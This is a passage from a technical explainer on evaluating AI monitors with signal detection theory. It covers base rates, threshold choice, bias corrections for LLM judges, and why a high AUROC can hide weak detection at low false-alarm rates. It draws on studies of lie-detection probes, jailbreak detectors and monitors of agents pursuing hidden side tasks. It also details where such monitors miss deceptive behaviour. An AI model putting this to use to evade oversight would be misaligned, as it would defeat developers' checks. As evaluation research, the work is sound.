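Both rows describe the same test. Sensitivity calculated from the counts is about 1.8 in each, while c is 0.08 with the low threshold and 1.75 with the high one. The high threshold classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

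The National Research Council also applied the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of the suspects who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold, whereas between 95% and 99.5% of the employees who fail are innocent. The committee found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per hit far more than accuracy or the threshold did. That number is about 1,000 times higher at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 2, which follows from the odds formula because the odds at those two base rates differ by a factor of 999.

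The committee's table assumes a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supports. The National Research Council committee found a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, and it thought that laboratory studies tended to overestimate accuracy. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. Congress had told the Department of Energy to take the committee's review into account in revamping its polygraph programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

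Low precision matters less if somebody can check the flags. The committee pointed out that doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. No such follow-up test existed for people flagged by the polygraph. AI developers are often better placed, because a reviewer can read the flagged transcript and see what the model did.

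A second automated check can also help. Suppose it has the same 95% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate as the monitor above, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, requiring both to flag an output would raise precision from 0.9% to 47% and still catch 90% of the bad outputs. In practice, two language models reading the same transcript probably share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller.

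### Where to put the threshold

Even a better detector needs someone to choose a threshold. CREATE (2022), a report from a homeland security research centre at the University of Southern California, notes that dangerous and harmless people will overlap on any predictive index, however accurate the algorithm.

Minimising expected loss gives a rule for choosing the threshold. Suppose a detector has evidence of strength x about an output. Flagging does harm only if the output is good, so its expected loss is the probability that the output is good, given x, times the loss from a false alarm. Passing the output does harm only if it is bad, so its expected loss is the probability that the output is bad, given x, times the loss from a miss. The detector should flag the output when flagging has the lower expected loss.

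By Bayes' rule, the odds that the output is bad are p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often evidence of strength x comes from bad outputs than from good ones. Putting this into the comparison of costs gives the rule: flag if

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

Call the right-hand side β. If the evidence follows bell curves with equal spread, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(d'(x − d'/2)). Taking logarithms, the detector should flag if x − d'/2 is greater than ln(β)/d'. Response bias is measured from the same midpoint, d'/2, so its best value is

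c = ln(β)/d'

The table applies the formula to a detector with a d' of 2 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 63% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 84% | 16% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | −1.15 | 98% | 56% | 0.2% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the detector should miss more than 99% of the bad outputs, because any lower threshold would add more false alarms than hits. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, that harm almost exactly offsets the rarity of bad outputs, and the best threshold is neutral. Reviewers would then read about 188 false alarms for every hit, which is worthwhile when misses are so harmful.

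A detector's bias can therefore be correct even if it is strong or differs from another detector's. The best c gets closer to zero as d' increases, because a more sensitive detector depends less on the base rate. With equal costs and the same base rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector with a d' of 4 should have a c of 1.73, half that of the detector in the table, and would catch 61% of the bad outputs.

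The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad a miss must be relative to a false alarm for a detector's threshold to be the best one. This takes the base rate and the detector's β, which is e^(c × d'). The polygraph's low threshold is best if missing a spy is about 870 times as bad as failing a loyal employee, and the high threshold is best if it is about 40 times as bad. Reviewer B from the earlier example, with a d' of 2.36 and a c of −0.87, would be right to flag so readily if bad and good answers were equally common and a miss were about eight times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 answer in 100 were bad, a miss would have to be nearly 800 times as bad.

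Scientific evidence can't settle these ratios. The National Research Council called the choice a value judgement and thought elected officials or their appointees should make it. Its committee also heard that several agencies set thresholds at which few employees failed the test. Such a test might still deter spying, a benefit the calculation above leaves out.

Developers who can't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may still know how much their reviewers can read. With a d' of 2 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a team that can read 1% of all outputs should set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of them, and will catch about 37% of the bad ones. Reading 1% of outputs is the right amount only if a miss is about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. If the team thinks a miss is far worse than that, it should hire more reviewers or find a better detector.

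The calculation depends heavily on the shape of the evidence far from the average. In the table's top row the best false-alarm rate is about 4 in a million, and no ordinary test can confirm that a bell curve is accurate that far out. The formula for c also fails if the spreads differ. An evaluator with full scores can avoid both assumptions by calculating the average cost at each cut-off and choosing the cheapest:

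average cost = p(1 − H) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p)F × (cost of a false alarm)

This still requires enough good outputs to measure F where it is very small.

Some misses also do more harm than others. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, observe that signal detection research typically ignores uncertainty about the value of outcomes, while economic research typically ignores uncertainty about the evidence. A monitor's users face both kinds of uncertainty. If the worst misbehaviour also leaves the strongest evidence, the bad outputs near the threshold are milder than average, and the harm from missing one of those should determine the threshold.

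### How often the model misbehaves

A developer may care less about any single output than about how often a model misbehaves, perhaps to compare a new version with an old one. The obvious estimate is the flag rate, r, the share of all outputs that the monitor flags. But this includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

r = pH + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives

p = (r − F)/(H − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J.

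Suppose a monitor with a hit rate of 84% flags 3% of a model's outputs. If its false-alarm rate is 2%, the base rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.84 − 0.02), or 1.2%. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, the base rate is 2.4%. If it is 3%, the base rate is zero and every flag is a false alarm. The flag rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves, and an evaluator who is unsure whether the false-alarm rate is 2% or 3% can't tell from it whether the model misbehaves at all.

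The same problem affects benchmark scores from language-model judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw share of answers a judge accepts is generally a biased estimate of a model's accuracy. (They treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so their specificity is H here, and one minus their sensitivity is F. J is the same either way.) One of their examples is a judge that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, this judge flags 13% of them, and if half are wrong, it flags 40%. The flagged share matches the true error rate only when a quarter of the answers are wrong. The model looks worse than it is when fewer are wrong, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and better than it is when more are wrong.

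The bias also shrinks differences between models. A true gap of 10 percentage points becomes 6 points in the raw scores, because the judge's J is 0.6.

To apply the correction, an evaluator needs a calibration set, a sample of outputs with both the judge's verdicts and human labels, from which to estimate H and F. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that takes account of errors in these estimates as well as in the flag rate. Without some small-sample adjustments, the variance behind it is

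[r(1 − r)/n + p²H(1 − H)/n_bad + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/n_good] / (H − F)²

where n is the number of outputs the judge has checked, and n_bad and n_good are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. If bad outputs are rare, p² is tiny and nearly all the calibration error comes from F. Suppose the monitor above flags 3% of 10,000 outputs, and people label a further 1,000 drawn at random. With an F of 2%, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about zero to 2.4%, and the uncertainty in F accounts for about 80% of the variance.

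Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They estimated how often each of six models won, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction reduced the bias in all six estimates. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

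An evaluator with human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of outputs that the humans labelled bad. Lee and colleagues found that for Chatbot Arena, human labels alone would give a less variable estimate than any of the seven judges they examined, even if each judge could grade an unlimited number of answers. But on an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using.

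Their formula implies that judges must be very accurate to help in this way. If a judge makes both kinds of error equally often, J must be above about 0.71 even when half the outputs are bad. When 1% are bad, both error rates must be below about 1%. The correction is more attractive if an evaluator can estimate H and F once and reuse them without new labels for many models or months of outputs, but this works only if H and F stay the same.

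### Using one correction for two models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when H and F differ between models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the models' reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

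Gemma 3's true accuracy on the biology questions was 76.6%, compared with 71.8% for Qwen. The table gives estimates of Gemma 3's lead in percentage points. The shared correction uses the H and F from Qwen's answers for both models, and the separate correction uses each model's own.

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
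| Shared correction | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate correction (95% interval) | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) |

The raw verdicts wrongly put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction multiplied its lead by about 2.6 with Mistral Large as judge and 1.9 with Gemma 4. The 95% intervals for both methods excluded zero, so an evaluator would have confidently reported the wrong winner.

Mistral Large's error rates show how this happened. It flagged 35% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones, for a J of only 0.09. For Qwen, it flagged 40% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, for a J of 0.38. Its sensitivity (d') was about 0.3 for Gemma 3 and 2.0 for Qwen. On the test questions, it flagged 30.1% of Gemma 3's answers. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on Qwen gives (0.301 − 0.012)/0.383, or about 75% wrong, when the true figure was 23%.

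Both judges flagged the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause may be how Gemma 3 wrote its reasoning more than a weakness in either judge.

A shared correction cannot reverse the order of two models, because it subtracts the same F from both flag rates and divides by the same J. The estimated gap is therefore the raw gap divided by J. If the raw gap has the wrong sign, the correction keeps that sign and enlarges the error. Separate corrections avoid this, but their intervals in the table cover most of the possible range because they divide by a J near zero.

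Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, with confidence intervals, before trusting a comparison. These checks would have given clear warning in biology but gave none in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

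Raw comparisons can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers when only 33% were correct, but it overstated Qwen's accuracy by nearly as much. The errors cancelled, so the raw gap of 2.5 points between the two models was almost exactly the true gap.

A shared correction can also be wrong when J is equal for both models, because J can stay the same when only the response bias changes. Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on one model's outputs, and rates of 90% and 20% on another's. In both cases J is 0.70 and d' is 2.12, but c is +0.22 for the first model and −0.22 for the second. Using the first model's rates to correct the second model's results would overstate the second model's share of bad outputs by 0.10/0.70, or about 14 percentage points. So it seems wise to compare H and F as well as J, which is also commonly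 used to choose between judges.

A monitor used on successive versions of a model has the same weakness. If a new version's harmless outputs look more suspicious, F may rise from 2% to 3%. The flag rate would then rise by about one percentage point, and developers who kept using the old F would think misbehaviour had roughly doubled.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data as the Rogan–Gladen correction but doesn't estimate H and F. An evaluator takes the monitor's flag rate on the large unlabelled set and subtracts its average error on a labelled sample. For example, if the monitor flags 3.1% of 1,000 labelled outputs but only 1.3% are bad, it overstates the base rate by 1.8 percentage points. If it also flags 3.0% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs, the PPI estimate is 1.2%.

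This method gives the verdicts too much weight when the monitor is poor, because noise in them enters the estimate in full. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adds only part of the information from the verdicts:

p = (share bad in the labelled sample) + λ × (flag rate in the unlabelled set − flag rate in the labelled sample)

When λ is 0, the evaluator ignores the monitor, and when λ is 1, the formula is ordinary PPI. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable.

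The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the monitor with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, when the true base rate is 1.2%. As before, the monitor checks 10,000 outputs and people label 1,000 more.

| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.2 |
| PPI | ±1.0 |
| PPI++ | ±0.6 |

Only PPI++ improves on the human labels, and not by much. The best λ here is about 0.3, because most of the monitor's flags are false alarms.

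Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. In their simulations with a J of 0.2, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. They also used two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

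Chen and colleagues had only 40 to 50 human labels for each comparison. By the usual formula, that many labels alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing, and PPI++ mainly kept them from making the estimates worse.

PPI++ also did best in Fiedler's biology comparison, where it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead. But it estimated the lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8, and doubling the number of labels hardly changed the estimate. Part of the reason may be an unrepresentative set of questions, since the method relies mostly on the labelled questions when J is small, and all of these estimates drew on the same third of the benchmark.

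Chen and colleagues' results apply when the labelled outputs are a random sample from the population of interest. Lee and colleagues consider a calibration set with a different base rate, which is common because evaluators often collect extra bad outputs to measure H. PPI is then biased, because the monitor's average error depends on the mix of bad and good outputs. Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased if H and F are the same in the calibration set and the population. An evaluator with a random sample from the population should therefore prefer PPI++, while one with an older or deliberately enriched set has to use Rogan–Gladen and hope that this condition holds.

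Both methods assume the human labels are correct. If 1.2% of outputs are bad, and people catch all of them but also wrongly flag 1% of the good ones, they will label about 2.2% of outputs as bad. Calibrating against their labels will not remove that error.

Random sampling usually misses very rare behaviour. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of containing no bad ones. Reviewers' time is better spent reading flagged outputs. In a million outputs, the monitor with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,100, and reviewers who read them all would find 95 bad ones, which sets a firm lower limit on the base rate. The upper limit depends on the outputs that the monitor let pass. If reviewers also read 3,000 of those and found nothing bad, the monitor could still have missed up to about 1,000 bad outputs, so the total could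 be anywhere from 95 to roughly 1,100 per million.

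## Monitors that give scores: ranking well and working at a threshold

When misbehaviour is rare, a monitor is only useful if it raises very few false alarms. Yet researchers who build monitors that give scores mostly report AUROC, which covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Much of their work is on activation probes, which are small classifiers, often just weighted sums, trained to predict something about a model from its internal activations, such as whether the model is lying.

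### Why researchers report AUROC

A researcher who trains a probe often wants to know whether the activations contain any information about lying. AUROC suits that purpose because it doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

An early probe, which later papers often use as a baseline, shows why that matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained it in 2025 on the activations of a model prompted to be honest or to deceive, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the hit rate to 73.2%. If the evidence followed bell curves of equal spread, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 12% to catch 96%. Its AUROC would stay the same, because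 changing the threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks responses.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) use AUROC as their main measure in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained several kinds of probe and tested them on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open-weight models. They argue that AUROC shows how well lies and honest answers separate inside a model, regardless of the threshold. They accept that a deployed lie detector needs a strict limit on false alarms, but leave that to later work.

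Their own results support part of this defence. Besides AUROC, they report the hit rate when a probe flags every answer to which it gives at least a 50% probability of being a lie. These are the figures for their simplest probe, reading a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1:

| Kind of lie | AUROC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the model's own identity | 0.84 | 99% |
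| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% |

In the third row, the AUROC of 0.31 is a much better guide than the 76% hit rate, because it shows that the probe usually gives honest answers the higher score. Moustafa and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, but the AUROC sets a minimum for it. The hit rate never falls as the threshold is lowered, so the AUROC is at least H × (1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. With H at 0.76 and an AUROC of 0.31, F must be at least 59%.

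However, a low AUROC doesn't show that the information is missing. Reversing the scores in the last row would turn 0.13 into 0.87, and Moustafa and colleagues point out that the probe learned a direction that runs the wrong way for this kind of lie. When they trained a new probe on half of that test set, using activations from a follow-up question, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the other half. The low figures show that what the probe learned from one kind of lie doesn't transfer to another. A probe trained on the right kind of lie can show that a signal exists, although it may also pick up something that merely accompanies lying in that test set.

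Leaving out results at low false-alarm rates did little harm in this study because these probes are too weak to deploy. Assuming equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to a hit rate of only about 18% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The omission matters more for monitors with an AUROC above 0.9, which look ready to use.

### What a high AUROC guarantees

AUROC is the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates, with equal weight on each. False-alarm rates between 0 and 1% therefore contribute at most 0.01. A monitor that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

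A similar argument gives the lowest hit rate that is consistent with a given AUROC. If a monitor has a hit rate of H at a false-alarm rate of F, the area is largest when its hit rate is already H at every stricter threshold and 100% at every looser one. So AUROC can't exceed F × H + (1 − F), which rearranges to

H ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/F

The table compares this guarantee with the hit rate that bell curves of equal spread would give.

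| AUROC | Guaranteed H at F = 5% | Equal-spread H at F = 5% | Guaranteed H at F = 1% | Equal-spread H at F = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 57% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 60% | 90% | 0% | 72% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 95% | 0% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 99.7% | 90% | 98% |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 can still catch nothing at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Most monitors do much better than that, but some fall well short of the equal-spread figure. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure to misreport their work, includes a probe for false reports with an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs, compared with the roughly 26 it would have caught if the spreads were equal. It caught 21 with the threshold set for 2% and all 37 with it set for 5%.

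AUROC can also rank monitors in the wrong order for the false-alarm rate at which they will be used. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. On Llama 3, a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, had a mean AUROC of 0.962 across twelve families of jailbreak, against 0.938 for a linear probe. When false alarms were limited to 5%, MTK caught 74% of jailbreaks and the probe caught 68%. When they were limited to 1%, MTK caught 17% and the probe caught 42%.

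AUROC can hide how much better one monitor is than another at a low false-alarm rate. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false, and then used the probes to look for agents pursuing a hidden side task. In one of the two test environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% and the best text monitor, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, had 97.7%. But on the largest Qwen model, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor using Kimi K3.

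This is the most favourable evidence for probes at a strict threshold, but Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data, which guaranteed the 1% false-positive rate. They warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

A single AUROC can also combine behaviour that a monitor detects easily with behaviour it hardly detects. The probes in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) have AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models. They distinguish truthful answers almost perfectly from lies that a prompt had asked for, but barely distinguish them from spontaneous lies, which are presumably the ones a developer most wants to catch. When a test contains two kinds of bad output, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. If 90% of the lies were prompted and had an AUROC of 0.99,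 and the rest were spontaneous and had an AUROC of 0.55, the overall AUROC would be about 0.95.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, ask a model how likely its own answer is to be correct and treat a low figure as evidence of deception. The AUROC reaches 0.99 when a prompt asks for a false answer and 0.89 when the model deceives without such a prompt. But the model reports its belief in ten categories, which allow only nine cut-offs, so there may be no cut-off with a false-alarm rate near 1%.

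### Gao's audit

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined what happens when somebody has to choose a threshold before using a monitor. The audit covers four prediction tasks:

- whether the stakes in a user's input are high (Models Under Pressure)
- whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request (LASR)
- whether an agent will carry out an attacker's instructions hidden in the output of a tool (AgentDojo)
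- whether an agent using a web browser will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench)

In each task, the signal is the event that the monitor predicts, although a refusal isn't necessarily bad. For each task, Gao compared a text-only monitor, a probe, and a combination of the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate calibration data, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within a limit of 5% or 10%.

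| Task and monitor | AUROC | H with 5% budget (actual F) | H with 10% budget (actual F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, text only | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| High stakes, combined | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, probe on last token | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo, probe on average activation | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
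| Web agent, probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

(The AUROC of 0.922 treats each attempt at a task separately, while the hit rates beside it group ten attempts together.)

Gao decided in advance that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% at both budgets, and none did. Gao acknowledges that the 80% figure is a choice, and someone with no other safeguard might find 64% useful. The four tasks aren't a random sample, so the audit can't show how often probes fail in general.

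Probes helped in two of the tasks. Adding activations to the text monitor for high-stakes inputs raised AUROC by less than two points, but raised the hit rate at the 5% budget by 26 points (95% interval 15 to 43). At the 10% budget, the gain in hit rate was about 8 points and the interval included zero.

The audit identifies three separate reasons why a monitor with a high AUROC can disappoint at its threshold, and they call for different remedies.

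### Too few good examples to set a threshold

Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest score among m good examples. The true false-alarm rate will exceed a limit α only if all m examples happened to miss the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is within the limit, the evaluator needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

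m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α)

This gives 29 good examples for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The examples must be independent draws from the same population as the outputs the monitor will see, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten examples.

Gao had only 23 independent good examples for the web agent, too few for the procedure to set a threshold even at the 10% budget. Without a threshold, the monitor flagged nothing, so its false-alarm rate was zero.

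A small calibration set that is just large enough also lowers the hit rate. If the threshold is the highest of the scores from m good outputs, the false-alarm rate averages 1/(m + 1). With 59 examples that is 1.7%, although the evaluator would have accepted 5%. More examples allow a lower threshold with the same confidence. If the threshold is the r-th highest score, the false-alarm rate averages r/(m + 1).

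| Task | Good examples | Threshold for 5% budget | Average F at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 69 | highest score | 1.4% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 12th highest | 3.2% |

On high-stakes inputs, the monitor's 64% hit rate came with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, not 5%. The same monitor caught 74% at 2.3%, so it would have caught at least that many at a true 5%. Its d' at the strict threshold is about 2.8, compared with the 2.4 implied by its AUROC, so it was more sensitive in the region that mattered than the AUROC suggests. The threshold was stricter than the budget required, and more good examples would probably have recovered some of the missing hits.

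### Too little separation in the tail

More calibration data wouldn't help much with the refusals. On them, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 2.4% to 9.1% between the two budgets, but its hit rate rose only from 72% to 78%. d' fell from about 2.6 to 2.1, as it does when scores vary more for signals than for noise. Some refusals apparently get scores typical of requests that the model answers, and no threshold with few false alarms will catch them. Even when Gao set the probe's threshold to target a 5% false-alarm rate, without the margin for 95% confidence, the probe caught only 75% of refusals.

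Some test requests had also appeared in the training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the result, with hit rates of 71% and 77%.

One remedy is to train the probe for the part of the ROC curve that its users need. Gao trained a probe on the refusals to maximise the area under the curve only for false-alarm rates up to 10%.

| Training goal | AUROC | Hit rate with 10% budget | Actual F |
|---|---|---|---|
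| Standard | 0.934 | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Area up to 10% only | 0.918 | 81.1% | 6.7% |

The new probe caught more refusals with fewer false alarms, although its AUROC was lower. A developer who chose between the two by AUROC would have picked the worse one for this budget. The evidence is only suggestive, because Gao had seen the test results before trying this. A similar attempt with the 5% budget lowered the hit rate from 72% to 57%.

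Tehabsim and colleagues found a case where the signals vary too little instead of too much. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of jailbreaks. It caught 11% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. These prompts were built in much the same way, and most of their scores fell in a narrow band just below the stricter threshold. At that threshold d' is only about 0.4, while the AUROC implies 2.2. A team able to review about two more false alarms per hundred harmless prompts could have used the looser threshold and caught every jailbreak in this family.

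For the same family on Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% with an AUROC of 0.918, while another detector, HiddenDetect, caught none with an AUROC of 0.09. Tehabsim and colleagues call failures like MTK's "operating-point failures" and those like HiddenDetect's "ranking failures". The hit rate is near zero in both cases, so an evaluator also needs the AUROC to know whether a different threshold might help.

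A detector's hit rate can also depend on the examples used to build it. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the stored examples that MTK uses for comparison, its hit rate for this family on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100% on the same test prompts.

### Thresholds that don't carry over

A threshold that gives few false alarms on the calibration data may give many more on other data. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the threshold for the 10% budget was the fifth-highest of 100 good scores, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 5% on average. But the probe flagged 14 of the 75 good test cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution.

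The text monitor and the combined monitor each flagged 15 of the 75, or 20.0%, so the fault doesn't seem specific to activations. More likely, all three monitors gave safe behaviour higher suspicion scores because the test tasks differed from the calibration tasks.

The change can be larger when a threshold set on curated prompts is applied to prompts from real users. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. MTK's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. The linear probe and a simple filter for unusual text also had false-alarm rates above 5% on every model.

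Resetting MTK's thresholds on other real-user prompts lowered its false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. On Llama 2, its average hit rate over the twelve families also fell, from 97% to 57%. The threshold that gave the 97% hit rate had flagged nearly a quarter of harmless user prompts.

A new threshold can't fix errors caused by worse ranking. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five detectors that read activations had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad set of harmful and harmless items, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 closely matched harmful and harmless pairs. With their old thresholds, the detectors flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless items. Choosing thresholds on matched pairs still left many errors, because the detectors were also less able to tell the two versions apart.

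A threshold set on one dataset sometimes works on another. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, moved thresholds between datasets and stayed within its 15% risk limit in 19 of 20 transfers. In the other, the risk was 15.5%. The thresholds were cautious enough that the risk had been well below the limit before the transfer, and this margin absorbed much of the change. They were also inefficient on the new data, and the paper recommends recalibrating for a new setting. A cautious threshold gives some protection against a change in the data, but it also leads to missed outputs or extra work for the monitor's users.

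### What counts as one alarm

A false-alarm rate of 5% can mean 5% of checks or 5% of tasks, and an agent's task may involve many checks. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, with independent errors and a 5% false-alarm rate each time, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 23% with five checks and 64% with 20. If the errors aren't independent, the rate for ten checks can be anywhere from 5%, when all the false alarms occur in the same tasks, to 50%, when no task has more than one. The rate per check and the number of checks therefore aren't enough to work out the rate per task.

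Gao avoids this problem by taking the highest score in each harmless task and setting the threshold on those. This method doesn't assume that the checks are independent, but it makes the threshold stricter. For ten independent checks to have a combined false-alarm rate of 5%, each must have a rate of about 0.5%. If d' is 2.5 and the misbehaviour is visible at only one check, lowering that check's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% reduces the chance of catching it there from 80% to 47%.

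*AgentDecept* counts hits per run but false alarms per turn, and a run has many turns. The threshold that caught all 37 deceptive runs had a 5% false-alarm rate per turn, so if harmless runs had ten turns with independent errors, about 40% of them would also have raised an alarm. The ROC curve might look much less impressive if both were counted per run.

A similar difference helps explain Gao's result for the AgentDojo probe, which had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single attempts. For the hit rate, Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task into a case, because a real agent might retry. A case counts as a false alarm if the probe flagged at least one safe attempt, and as a hit if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt. To keep false alarms rare, the threshold had to be above the highest safe score in nearly every case, and no unsafe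 attempt scored above it.

Gao reports how the other AgentDojo monitors would do with fewer attempts. With the 5% budget and only one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases instead of 5%, and the combined monitor caught 14% instead of 3%. The single-attempt figures come from just 14 unsafe cases. When Gao analyzed each of the ten attempts separately, the text monitor's hit rate with the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%. The probe's score of zero out of 38 is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on an agent that tries each task once.

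Even when the rate is measured per task, false alarms can be concentrated in one kind of task. With the 5% budget, the AgentDojo text monitor flagged 2.7% of good cases overall, but both false alarms came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where its false alarm rate was 14%. All of the monitors' hits came from Slack tasks too. A team that used the monitor mainly for Slack would therefore have a false alarm rate far above 2.7%, and the monitor might catch nothing in other tasks.

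## Single-number summaries and what they hide

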